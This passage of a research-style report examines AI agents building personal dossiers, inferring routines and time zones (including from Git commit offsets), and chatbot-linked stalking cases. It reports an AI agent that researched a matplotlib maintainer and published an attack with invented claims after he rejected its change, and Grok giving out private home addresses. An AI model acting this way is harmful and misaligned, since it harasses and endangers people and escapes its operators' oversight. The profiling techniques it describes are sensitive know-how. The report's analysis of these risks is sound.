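Volunteers' impressions can't show whether the agent was better than a professional, so Paleka and colleagues also hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering family, relationships, where they lived and other details of their lives. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov gives these results:

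| Investigator | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Private investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

Almost all of the investigators' cost is their time, which comes to $288 for four hours at $72 an hour. The agent did equally well for about an eighteenth of the cost.

The agent's later answers cost more than its early ones. With about 12.6 questions per person, 55% is roughly seven right answers. Each cost the investigators about $41 and the agent about $2.30. Spending another $54 gave the agent about three more right answers, at nearly $19 each. That is still less than half the investigators' cost per answer, but the increase suggests that the cheapest facts are also the easiest to find and that a complete account of someone's life would cost much more.

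The comparison is good evidence that the agent was much cheaper at online research, but weak evidence that it was a better investigator. The investigators could not interview anyone or visit a place, as private investigators often do in their work. They also stopped after about four hours and might have scored higher with more time, as the agent did with a larger budget. With only seven volunteers, one who was very easy or very hard to research could have changed the percentages noticeably.

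In February, Lermen and colleagues argued that language models mostly save money and don't find anything a skilled person would miss. The December results give some reason to doubt that. The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered, and 12% of the volunteers doubted that any specialist could have compiled their dossier. But an investigator with 30 hours instead of four might have answered many of those 15, so the results don't show whether the agent can do something people can't or simply works longer for less money than anyone would pay a person.

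### Errors in the dossiers

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. The researchers examined 20 of the dossiers in detail and found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted, according to Antipov.

These figures are compatible because the dossiers are long. If 3% of statements are false and the errors are independent, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one false statement. A dossier with 300 statements would contain about nine, and its reader would not know which ones were false.

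Most of the mistakes did little harm. In one dossier, the agent said a Facebook account belonged to the volunteer's sister, when a family had made it for their cat. Among the more serious mistakes, the agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. It adds that people are more likely to believe a false statement when it appears among thousands of words that are true.

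The volunteers could recognise these errors because the dossiers were about them. A stranger who ordered the same dossier could not, and might turn up at an address where the target had never lived. An ex-partner would probably know that the target has no sister, but not whether a recent address is right.

### Addresses, travel and daily schedules

The agent in the December study occasionally found home addresses, according to Paleka and colleagues. In one case, it inferred the address from the domain name of a family's email address, which abbreviated their street and house number. The volunteer believed that the home address wasn't recorded anywhere on the internet. Language models make similar inferences from single posts, but this agent first had to find the email address.

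The agent also reconstructed some volunteers' travel histories, according to Antipov. A travel history can show that someone was away in a particular week, and a beach photograph may show it while they are still there. But a travel history doesn't show when they leave for work or which evenings they spend at home, unless the same trips recur. The volunteer's overlapping relationships show that the agent can combine dates from different sources, but those dates were months or years apart, not hours.

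The clearest example of an inferred routine involves a volunteer in the study by Chen and colleagues. From the volunteer's name, the agent found their homepage, which linked to a public social media account about their hobbies. Many posts had geotags and times. They clustered around cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, while weekend posts regularly came from another. The agent inferred the weekly journey between the cities and the location of the family home. It also estimated the volunteer's income from how often they ate at expensive restaurants. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was deeply shocked.

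In 2019, LPAuditor found homes and workplaces from timestamped coordinates, and it would probably have detected the same two clusters that pointed to the weekly journey. But somebody had to give LPAuditor the account, while the agent found it by itself, starting from a name. The agent could also interpret the restaurant posts.

This was one case, and the person had geotagged their posts for a long time. The test's 92.3% accuracy covers facts of every kind, from jobs to relationships, so it does not measure how often the agent gets a routine right. Chen and colleagues also describe how an agent could combine a workplace on LinkedIn with gym check-ins to work out someone's commute, but this illustrates the risk and is not a result.

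The February study covers schedules even less, because its system matched people by their jobs, interests and opinions. The system could still help someone learn a person's routine. If the owner of teaspoon_atlas had a second account under their own name that mentioned an employer and a neighbourhood, a stranger who linked the two accounts could connect the silent Tuesday evenings to a place.

### What cheaper investigation does to practical obscurity

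Paleka and colleagues begin from the idea that cost has always protected privacy online, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". An investigation is worth its price to someone only if:

(chance that it succeeds) × (value of success) > (cost of the investigation)

Suppose a fraudster expects one dossier in ten to lead to a theft of $1,500. The average dossier is then worth $150. Thirty hours of an investigator's time would cost about $2,200, so the fraudster would lose money on nearly every target. An agent's dossier costs about $100, leaving an average profit of about $50. The targets are no longer protected by the high cost of an investigation, even though they have posted nothing new and no source has become more public.

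The time and money required also limit how many people anyone can investigate. At 30 hours each, dossiers on 10,000 people would take about 150 investigators working full time for a year. With the agent, they would cost about $1 million, and many copies of it could run at once. A government or a large company could afford that, though most criminals could not. Chen and colleagues' shorter profiles would cost less than $30,000 for the same number of people.

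An obsessed ex-partner might well have paid $284, or done 30 hours of searching unpaid, so for them the agent mainly replaces skill and patience. They also don't have to hire an investigator, who might ask why they want a former partner's address, although an AI service may also refuse such a request.

Some obscurity remains. Even with the larger budget, the agent failed to answer 22% of the questions correctly, and in February about a third of the Hacker News users went unidentified, though they had never tried to hide. Lower costs also won't help an agent find facts that nobody has put online. Obscurity now depends less on how scattered the facts are and more on whether they are online at all, and often a relative, an employer or a choir decides that.

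Courts have sometimes protected people from having public facts about them combined. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its results. The court reasoned that a search engine's ability to combine information can interfere with privacy even when every source is public. They also cite the mosaic theory, under which some US courts treat long-term collection of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if each movement could be observed individually. The European judgment imposed a duty on a search engine and the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so neither was written for a private person who asks an agent to find and combine the same facts.

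## 2024 to 2026: language models and the timing of daily life

The agents of 2026 found names, addresses and past trips, but their developers did not measure how often the agents could work out when someone sleeps or goes to work. No published study appears to have tested how accurately a language model can infer real people's bedtimes, working hours or weekly movements from their public posts alone. One volunteer confirmed the weekly journey that Chen and colleagues' agent had inferred. Peng and colleagues' test set includes daily routines, but its users are invented.

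In *Identifying Sleep-Deprived Authors of Tweets*, Melvin, Jamal and colleagues (2019) followed first-year university students on Twitter while the students wore sleep trackers and filled in weekly surveys. The researchers used the trackers' nightly records to help label tweets as written by a sleep-deprived person or not. They wanted to detect tiredness rather than bedtimes, and their work came three years before ChatGPT, but the same design could test whether a language model can infer bedtimes from posts. Until someone runs that test, the closest evidence comes from sensors in people's homes.

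### Smart-home sensors in 2024

In May 2024, researchers tested whether GPT-4 could help a burglar or stalker learn a household's habits from its sensor records. They assumed this person had obtained the records and could type simple requests into a chat window but could not program. The test used records from two flats in a public research dataset from 2011 and 2012. One flat had four motion sensors, four thermometers and a door sensor, and the other also had light sensors. The dataset includes labels for what the residents were doing, which the researchers cleaned up and used as the correct answers.

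GPT-4's timeline of a single day in the first flat was right for 14 of the 24 hours. It correctly identified the night's sleep and breakfast. From noon, it wrongly added a lunch and a dinner, although the kitchen sensor had detected nothing, and it missed the period when the resident was out, which is what a burglar would most want to know.

Even the 14 hours may depend little on the sensor readings. When the researchers gave the models no data at all, they still produced believable days for a baker, a student and a shift worker. A timeline with sleep until six and breakfast at eight will match many homes by chance. The researchers suspected that the models were relying on general knowledge of daily routines and ignoring the readings.

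GPT-4 did much worse when asked for the resident's routine over a week. Most attempts produced nonsense, such as an activity that lasted from 12:00 to 12:00. The only usable report covered ten activities on each of seven days, and 11 of its 70 entries were right. Ten of those 11 concerned coming home or relaxing in the evening. On all seven days, GPT-4 was wrong about sleep, leaving home and being away.

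It had mixed success with unusual events. In the second flat, it correctly reported that a door had been open for over an hour and that the office light had been on for over ten hours. In the first flat, it reported only events that had not happened.

The researchers repeated the single-day test in November with the newer GPT-4o, which did worse. It listed some activities as lasting one minute and others as starting and ending at the same moment, and it left out parts of the day. The researchers also tried a longer, more structured request with weeks of labelled examples from the same flat. This made both models less accurate in almost every run, even though the examples included the day in question. One possible reason is that the chat service cut off the large files without warning.

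The researchers concluded that giving people access to language models does not automatically create a privacy risk of this kind. That was fair for two models from 2024 and a user who could not program, but it is a poor guide to the end of 2026, because many of the mistakes came from mishandling a long table, and a short program can avoid those.

### Agents that run code

A language model that reads a table directly can give a plausible time without counting anything. An agent can instead write a program that counts the events in each hour, run it and correct it if it fails. GPT-4's chat service could run some code in 2024, but it often stopped with an error and the researchers had to restart it. They recommended combining language models with specialised statistical methods, which an agent can now do for its user. Nobody appears to have repeated the smart-home tests with an agent.

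The calculations do not need a language model. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the length of a developer's working day by applying a fixed calculation to the times of their code commits. The median "daily active span" was 6.6 hours in one period and 12.4 hours in another. An agent would make this easier for someone who can't program, but the answer would be the same. Similarly, an agent that ran the Meyerson bedtime model correctly would be no more accurate than the original.

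Estimates of working time also depend on the settings chosen. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) estimated the working time behind 373 commits by starting a new session after any gap of more than three hours. The total was 137 hours over 29 days. With a two-hour gap it was 106 hours, and with a four-hour gap it was 162. The largest total is about 50% larger than the smallest, although the paper calls the grouping insensitive to the exact threshold. Someone who asks an agent for a person's working hours may get a single figure without learning that it depends on such a choice.

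Coding agents, which can run at any hour, did much of the work in that project. According to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), agents started more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A developer can give an agent a task and go to bed, so code that appears at 3 a.m. is now weaker evidence that its owner was awake. The figures don't show how often developers do this, and they count pull requests rather than commits.

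### Time zones in code commits

Post times usually don't include the poster's time zone, so the earlier methods could not distinguish a late bedtime from a home further west. Code commits often include it. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, stores the time of each commit as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, followed by the offset between UTC and the local time on the author's computer.

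If the owner of teaspoon_atlas also publishes code, each commit records the time in seconds and the local UTC offset. A commit made at 9:30 p.m. in Chicago in January has the offset −0600. One made at the same moment in Berlin, where it is 4:30 a.m., has the same number of seconds but the offset +0100. A winter of commits at −0600 would make Chicago more likely than Cleveland, which is at −0500, and would put the estimated bedtime of 05:00 UTC at 11 p.m. local time.

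A change of offset can also suggest travel. If the commits switch to +0100 for ten days in January and then return to −0600, the author may have been in central Europe or west Africa. The mix of offsets can also help link accounts. *ALFAA* (2019), a method for finding developers who appear under several names, counted each identity's commits in each time zone and treated similar counts as one sign that two identities belonged to the same person.

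In December 2026, Paleka and colleagues listed inferring time zones from Git commits among the agent's methods that went beyond web search. Antipov reports that the agent also reconstructed travel histories, and that technical metadata was the source of some surprising findings, but does not connect the two. The finding therefore shows that an agent can get a time zone from commits. To get a trip from them, it would have to interpret a change of offset correctly, and such a change can have several other causes:

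- **Daylight saving.** Chicago moves from −0600 to −0500 in March, which is Cleveland's winter offset. A one-hour change that lasts until November is probably the clocks, while one that lasts four days is more likely to be a trip.
- **Places with the same offset.** On 1 January 2012, an offset of four hours fitted Moscow, Dubai, Tbilisi and Mauritius, among other places, according to *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2022). By August 2016, Moscow no longer fitted, because Russia had changed its clocks. *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (2022) adds that +0900 can mean Russia, Japan or Australia, depending on the date. A few offsets are more specific. Margin Research's *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (2025) attributes +0930 confidently to Australia.
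- **Servers and old records.** The offset belongs to the computer, so a developer who works on a remote server set to UTC will produce +0000 from anywhere. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* found too many commits at zero and blamed wrong settings and faulty conversions from older systems, among other causes. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) met the same problem in old Apache projects and ignored every commit before each project's first one outside UTC. A switch from −0600 to +0000 may therefore be a new server and not a holiday in London.
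- **Manual changes.** Authors can set the timestamp to anything they like when they create a commit or rewrite a project's history, as *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) points out.

Patterns of activity are harder to fake than offsets. Della Negra and colleagues call them "difficult to counterfeit", since someone would have to change their habits or schedule their posts for months. If a developer's commits show Tokyo's offset but always stop during Chicago's night, the pattern is probably the better evidence.

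### Night-time posting and depression

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Early Depression Detection in Social Media*, combined post times with a language model to recognise depression from as few Reddit posts as possible. Their test group contained 52 users who had reported a diagnosis and 349 others.

One part of the system turns each user's post times into a 24-hour curve. Each post adds a small peak at its time of day, and the peak's height depends on the hour and what the post says. In the other part, a language model scores each post from 0 to 5 for signs of depression and briefly describes the problem in the 16 highest-scoring posts. The system combines the two parts and decides after each new post whether to flag the user.

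The researchers removed or replaced parts of the system to see how much each contributed. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second score counts errors and also penalises late detection.

| Version | F1 (higher is better) | Early detection error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
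| Timing alone | 0.430 | 0.153 |
| Text without timing | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| Timing and text | 0.671 | 0.080 |
| Timing and text, with template matching instead of the language model | 0.655 | 0.103 |

The text was much more informative than the timing, and "timing alone" may not be an accurate label because the height of each peak depends partly on the words. Adding timing to text raised F1 by 0.038, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The full system averaged 0.645 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.028, and the 0.671 comes from the best run. The improvement in early detection is somewhat more convincing. The language model also helped mainly with speed, as it raised F1 by only 0.016 over the older template matching.

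None of this measures anyone's bedtime, because the Reddit data has no time zones and nobody asked the users when they slept. Yu and colleagues describe typical users without depression as nearly silent from 6 to 11 a.m. on the platform's clock, which they interpret as a sign of regular sleep. If that clock is UTC, those hours are 1 to 6 a.m. in New York in winter, so regular sleep is a plausible explanation for users on the US east coast. For someone in London, it would mean sleeping until 11 a.m. The system doesn't need users' time zones, because it detects irregular patterns rather than a particular bedtime.

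Yu and colleagues became more careful in how they described the curves before publication. They called them "sleep–wake rhythms" in the abstract they submitted in November 2025, but in the version published in May 2026 they call them "temporal activity patterns" and a behavioural proxy, not a measurement of sleep.

It is also unclear whether depressed people post more at night. *Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* compared depressed Twitter users with a random sample and found that they were less active from 3 to 6 a.m. and more active from 7 p.m. to midnight. Their daily rhythm had not shifted later overall. Anyone who inferred depression from a few posts at 4 a.m. could easily be wrong.

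### How the two approaches compare

The table sets the best available evidence for statistical methods beside that for language models.

| Question | Statistical methods | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| When does the person sleep? | Need at least 250 posts and a known time zone. Within an hour for 57% of 159 Reddit users. | No test on posts. With sensor data, GPT-4 was right about one night and wrong about all seven in another week. |
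| What is the time zone? | Need up to 1,000 comments from a community. Exactly right for 74% of communities, with no comparable test on individuals. | Need a few comments that hint at a place. GPT-4 was right about 86% of the locations that human readers could infer. |
| What is the weekly routine? | Need many posts with times and coordinates. LPAuditor found the right workplace for 56% of users whose workplace was known. | One confirmed case, a weekly journey inferred from geotagged posts. |

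The percentages are not directly comparable because the 86% measures places rather than time zones, and the accounts probably contained more personal information than most. But a time zone is easier to infer than a city, because a model that names the wrong city in the right region will often still get the time zone right. Language models are probably better than the statistical methods at finding one person's time zone, at least when that person writes about their surroundings. Only the statistical methods have a measured success rate for bedtimes.

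The two approaches also require different skills. To use a statistical method, someone has to collect the timestamps, write or adapt a program and account for clock changes. A language model needs only a question in plain language, and an agent can also do the collecting and programming. The user still needs some skill to recognise a bad answer, because a bedtime estimated from 60 posts looks as precise as one estimated from 6,000 unless the agent reports how many posts it used.

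People were combining timing with text long before language models. Della Negra and colleagues describe programs that estimated where Twitter users lived from their post times, the places they mentioned, their dialect words, and their online contacts. The developers never reported how well timing worked by itself. Della Negra and colleagues think the programs probably needed the other clues because one person's posts are too few and too irregular to locate them by timing alone.

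### What a language model can add

The first way a language model can improve on a statistical estimate of bedtime is by identifying the user's time zone. If it wrongly placed teaspoon_atlas in London instead of Chicago, the estimated bedtime would be six hours off, and more careful counting would not correct the error.

A language model can also find explanations for irregular hours. If some of the account's posts mentioned night shifts at a hospital, a model could use them to separate the night-shift weeks from the rest, but this would leave less data for each pattern. If 120 of the 400 posts came from night-shift weeks, that group would have fewer than half of the 250 posts that the bedtime model requires. There would be good reason to distrust the combined estimate, but not enough posts to replace it.

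People sometimes say in their posts when they sleep. A language model that found such a remark would have the same kind of information that Meyerson and colleagues used to check their estimates, and it wouldn't need 250 posts. But the remark could be years old, and most people never make one.

Linked accounts are another source. If teaspoon_atlas had a second account that often posted at midnight, the estimated bedtime of 11 p.m. would be too early. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can find such accounts, but a wrong match would add a stranger's posts to the person's quiet hours and could make the estimate worse.

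A language model cannot find evidence of waking hours in posts that someone never wrote. Four hundred posts over a 13-week winter is about 4.4 a day, or 0.26 for each of 17 waking hours. If the posts are spread randomly over those hours, the chance of no posts during *t* waking hours is:

P(no posts) = *e*^(−0.26*t*)

The chance that a person who is awake posts nothing for one hour is 77%, so an hour without posts is almost as likely when they are awake as when they are asleep. For the three hours of a choir rehearsal, the chance is 46%, so even someone at home with nothing to do would post nothing during those hours on nearly half of Tuesday evenings.

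The chance that all 13 Tuesdays would be quiet is 0.46 to the power of 13, or less than one in 20,000. Real people post in bursts, so long silences are more common than this calculation implies, but the repetition would still be hard to dismiss as luck. It suggests that something regular happens on Tuesdays, but doesn't show what. An agent can look for the choir's calendar, and if there isn't one, it can only guess. Such guesses warrant caution, because GPT-4 invented a lunch to fill an empty afternoon in the smart-home tests.

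## 2025 to 2026: harassment with AI assistance

Knowing that someone sings in a choir on Tuesdays harms them only if somebody acts on it. A stalker can use a routine to prove that they are watching, to choose when to make contact, or to be waiting when the target arrives.

### How stalkers use a routine

Suppose the owner of teaspoon_atlas gets an anonymous message late one Tuesday asking how rehearsal went. It contains no threat, but the sender evidently knows where the owner spent the evening, and the owner can't tell what else the sender knows. Some stalkers do something similar in person. *Stalking Victimization, 2019* (Morgan and Truman, 2022) describes a US government survey in which 17% of people stalked in person said the stalker had secretly entered somewhere such as their home or car, and had done it so that they would find out. Among all stalking victims, 61% were afraid of not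 knowing what would happen next.

A routine can also show when someone is asleep or alone. The survey did not cover what time of day stalkers made contact, so it can't show how often they exploit this. For most targets an estimated bedtime would add little, because anyone can guess that people are asleep at 3 a.m. A stalker would learn more from posts showing that the target's flatmate is out every Thursday.

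There is much better evidence that stalkers go where they expect their victims to be. Morgan and Truman estimate that 3.4 million US residents aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019. They give separate percentages for stalking in person and stalking with technology, but some victims experienced both, so the table shows their counts as shares of all victims.

| What the stalker did | Victims | Share of all victims |
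|---|---|---|
| Followed or watched the victim | 1.34 million | 39% |
| Turned up at, or drove past, places the victim went | 1.12 million | 33% |
| Pressed friends or family for information | 0.96 million | 28% |
| Monitored the victim's activities on social media | 0.87 million | 26% |
| Waited for the victim at home, work, school or elsewhere | 0.72 million | 21% |
| Tracked the victim with a device or app | 0.39 million | 12% |

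About as many stalkers got information from friends and family as from social media. The social media figure is probably too low, since victims can report only the monitoring they discover, and reading someone's public posts leaves no sign. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT was released and had no questions about AI.

In the *Stalking Fact Sheet*, which uses a different national survey, 61% of women who had ever been stalked said the stalker had approached them or shown up somewhere, and 60% said the stalker had followed and watched them. Only 17% reported GPS tracking.

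About 24% of stalking victims in the 2019 survey changed their day-to-day activities to protect themselves, as did 34% of those stalked both in person and with technology.

### Chatbots in three stalking cases

The best-documented case involving a chatbot is that of Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. He harassed 11 women, several of them gym employees, in five states. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them from work, and published their names and locations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026). When a city's gyms banned him, he moved on to another city. One woman left her home and worked fewer hours because she feared he would come to her workplace. WPXI's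 *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reported his sentence in October.

ChatGPT encouraged Dadig, who called it his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* reports that he said ChatGPT had told him that critics made him relevant, that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women and visit places such as "athletic communities". Prosecutors took these remarks from Dadig's own account, so he may have embellished them. Pittsburgh gyms had already banned him in the summer of 2024, which suggests that the advice reinforced an existing habit. The advice named a type of place, but neither the indictment as reported nor the announcement of his plea describes ChatGPT finding a particular woman.

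After his girlfriend left him in early 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida, gave ChatGPT details of her routine himself, including her hobbies and the places she often went. He described a plan to wait in the car park of her gym and kill her if she rejected him, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He also pestered her through phone numbers generated by apps and kept asking about a man's comment on one of her TikTok videos.

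OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his ChatGPT messages, and police arrested him. An officer who read them saw signs of repeated rehearsal and planning, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The file did not include ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot discouraged him, went along with him or helped him plan. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges. 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. His use of a chatbot may have made the woman safer, since it alerted the police to his plan.

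In a third case, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, a woman alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports about her that resembled psychological assessments. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts. She says he later had ChatGPT encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her relatives with decoding instructions. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included making bomb threats.

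These are allegations. Doe does not have his chat logs and relies on the documents he sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, and emails he copied to her. She also alleges that OpenAI closed his account in August 2025, restored it the next day, and did not restrict it after she reported him in November. After she sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. A judge then ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

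Doe says the harassment forced her to change every aspect of her daily routine. But the chatbot help she describes in detail consists of flattering the man, writing reports and encoding a threat. He did not need a chatbot to identify her or her family.

Several other prosecutions with "AI" in the headlines involve fake sexual images. Joshua Stilman, of Michigan, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking after he used public pictures of a woman to generate nude images of her and threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Commerce Township Man Pleads Guilty*. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported a 15-year sentence for a man who used both real and AI-generated images and threatened violence. In a third case, WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student*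 (2026) described AI-generated nudes, fake accounts and racist messages. These cases show that posted photographs can be used for abuse, but AI was reportedly used to make images, not to work out where anyone was.

### Grok and home addresses

The clearest evidence of a chatbot giving out private addresses comes from journalists. In late 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of his front lawn on X. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that when other users asked about the photograph, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied with what appeared to be his exact home address. Grok had access to the name of the account that posted the photograph, so it may have looked up his address rather than located the house from the picture.

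For *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré tested the free version of Grok on 33 people who were not public figures. Most requests contained little more than a name and the word "address". Grok immediately gave a correct, current home address for ten people and an old address for seven. Four replies included a correct work address. In a dozen other cases, Grok gave details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused only once. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives without being asked, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

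The journalists supplied the names and did nothing more, so the test shows what a stalker could have obtained in December 2025, but not whether any stalker did. The 33 names they chose also don't give a reliable rate for the population. In another test, Grok drew up a plan for following a classmate around campus, according to Futurism's *Action Plan*. This is closer to helping someone track a routine, but the user was again a reporter and the pursuit was imaginary.

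As Dupré suggests, Grok probably found most of the addresses in databases run by data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) urges chatbot companies not to fuel doxxing (exposing someone's private details) that depends on these brokers. A person who posts nothing could therefore still have their address exposed.

Grok's mistakes are dangerous too. For 19 of the 33 names, it returned an out-of-date address or other people's details, although at least one list of similar names did include the right person's current address. A stalker who went to an old address would find the current resident, who would have no reason to expect a visit and might struggle to convince the stalker that the target had moved.

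A wrong inference about a routine can misdirect a stalker in the same way. Several choirs in a city may rehearse on Tuesdays, and a stalker looking for teaspoon_atlas might pick the wrong one and follow a different singer home. Errors can also endanger people around the target. A stalker who wrongly concluded from a few restaurant photographs that an ex-partner was seeing a colleague might target the colleague too.

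### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh and published an attack on him, apparently without anyone telling it to. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in any new contribution.

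The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. According to his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), it searched his past code contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". It also presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed as a lesson that a contributor's history could be used against them.

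Others have inferred time zones and working hours from records of code contributions, but nobody has reported that the agent tried to infer when Shambaugh slept or where he lived. He had already removed his details from data brokers' sites, which may have limited what the agent could find.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment". They said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and that their messages to it were usually five to ten words long. By their account, they did not order the attack or read it before it was published, and their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional". They left it running for six more days. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did.

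Shambaugh could not verify any of this. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Under its published instructions, the agent was not to "stand down" when it was right, but it was also not to leak private information.

The only timing analysis in the case was of the agent. Shambaugh reported in another post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The unbroken activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it can't show who wanted the attack. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but thought the pattern mostly reflected when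 American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them. The same problem could distort an estimate of a person's bedtime if most of their posts are replies.

Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had written the post, and did not fear a physical attack. Someone who received the same post without knowing an agent wrote it might reasonably suspect an obsessive human with a grudge.

### Strangers and people the victim knows

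Easy profiling should help strangers most, since they start with the least information. Strangers stalked 18% of the victims in the 2019 survey, or roughly 620,000 people. If finding an address takes one question to a chatbot, someone with little skill or patience might pursue a person they would otherwise have given up on.

But strangers could already find people without AI. *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026) describes two arrests that August. In Kent, Washington, police said a man had seen a woman on social media and decided to stalk her. In Batavia, Illinois, officers answering a call at 2:39 a.m. caught a man who police say had seen a woman on social media and "researched them and found their address". Komando does not report that either man used AI.

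Komando points to people-search websites that sell an address for as little as 95 cents, though the article does not show that either suspect used one. The article also carries advertising for a service that removes people from such sites, which gives Komando a commercial reason to stress the danger. If an address costs under a dollar, a chatbot saves a stalker little money. A language model would help a stalker more if it could reliably infer a weekly schedule from months of posts, but that remains untested.

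Better profiling could help even stalkers who know their victims, because some of them know little about the victim's routine. Of all victims, 67% knew their stalker. Partners, former partners, relatives, housemates and neighbours, who would often know a victim's home and habits, stalked 38% of victims. Friends, colleagues, customers and other acquaintances stalked another 29%, and a customer, for example, may know where someone works but nothing else about their day.

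Even an ex-partner's knowledge of someone's routine goes out of date. Stalking lasted two years or more for 24% of victims, and people change jobs, homes and gyms in that time, sometimes to escape. A former partner may then need current details that an AI agent can look up. The added danger is probably greatest for people who have moved or changed their habits to get away from someone, because their safety depends on that person not learning their new address or routine.

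### Few recorded cases

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented case appears to show a stalker using a language model to infer a victim's sleeping hours or weekly routine from their posts and then acting on the result. Few cases of other kinds have been documented. By February, Futurism had identified at least ten in which a chatbot had fed someone's fixation on another person. In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

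Lists of incidents count different things, so they don't settle the matter. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies Grok's disclosures as an incident that caused harm, on the grounds that exposing someone's data is itself a breach of privacy. The classification doesn't depend on a report that anyone went to one of the addresses.

Many cases probably go unrecorded. In 2019, only 29% of stalking victims told the police, and only 23% of those stalked solely with technology did. Among victims who did not report the stalking, 42% thought it was not important enough and 33% thought the police could do nothing.

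Even a victim who goes to the police may not know that AI was involved. Its use in the three stalking cases came to light because Dadig talked about ChatGPT on a podcast, Doe's former partner sent her reports ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI alerted the FBI about Zhou. A man who privately asked a chatbot for an address and then drove there would leave his victim with no more evidence than if he had used a search engine. Police could look for the conversation on his devices or request it from the company, but they would first need a reason to suspect it existed. The number of such cases is therefore unknown and could be small.

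## Refusals and tool restrictions in AI services since 2023

An AI company can close a stalker's account, limit the searches and programs that an agent may run, or train its model to refuse the stalker's requests. All three measures depend on recognising harmful use, which is hard when a stalker and an ordinary user want the same information.

### How refusal training works

A language model that has only learned to predict text rarely declines requests. To change this, developers train it further on example requests and replies, some of which are refusals, until it usually replies in a similar way.

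People, or another language model, then compare pairs of replies to the same request and choose the better one. In a common version of the method, a second program learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Suppose a user asks for a private person's home address. Reply A is a refusal and reply B gives the address. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the formula predicts that people would prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring replies.

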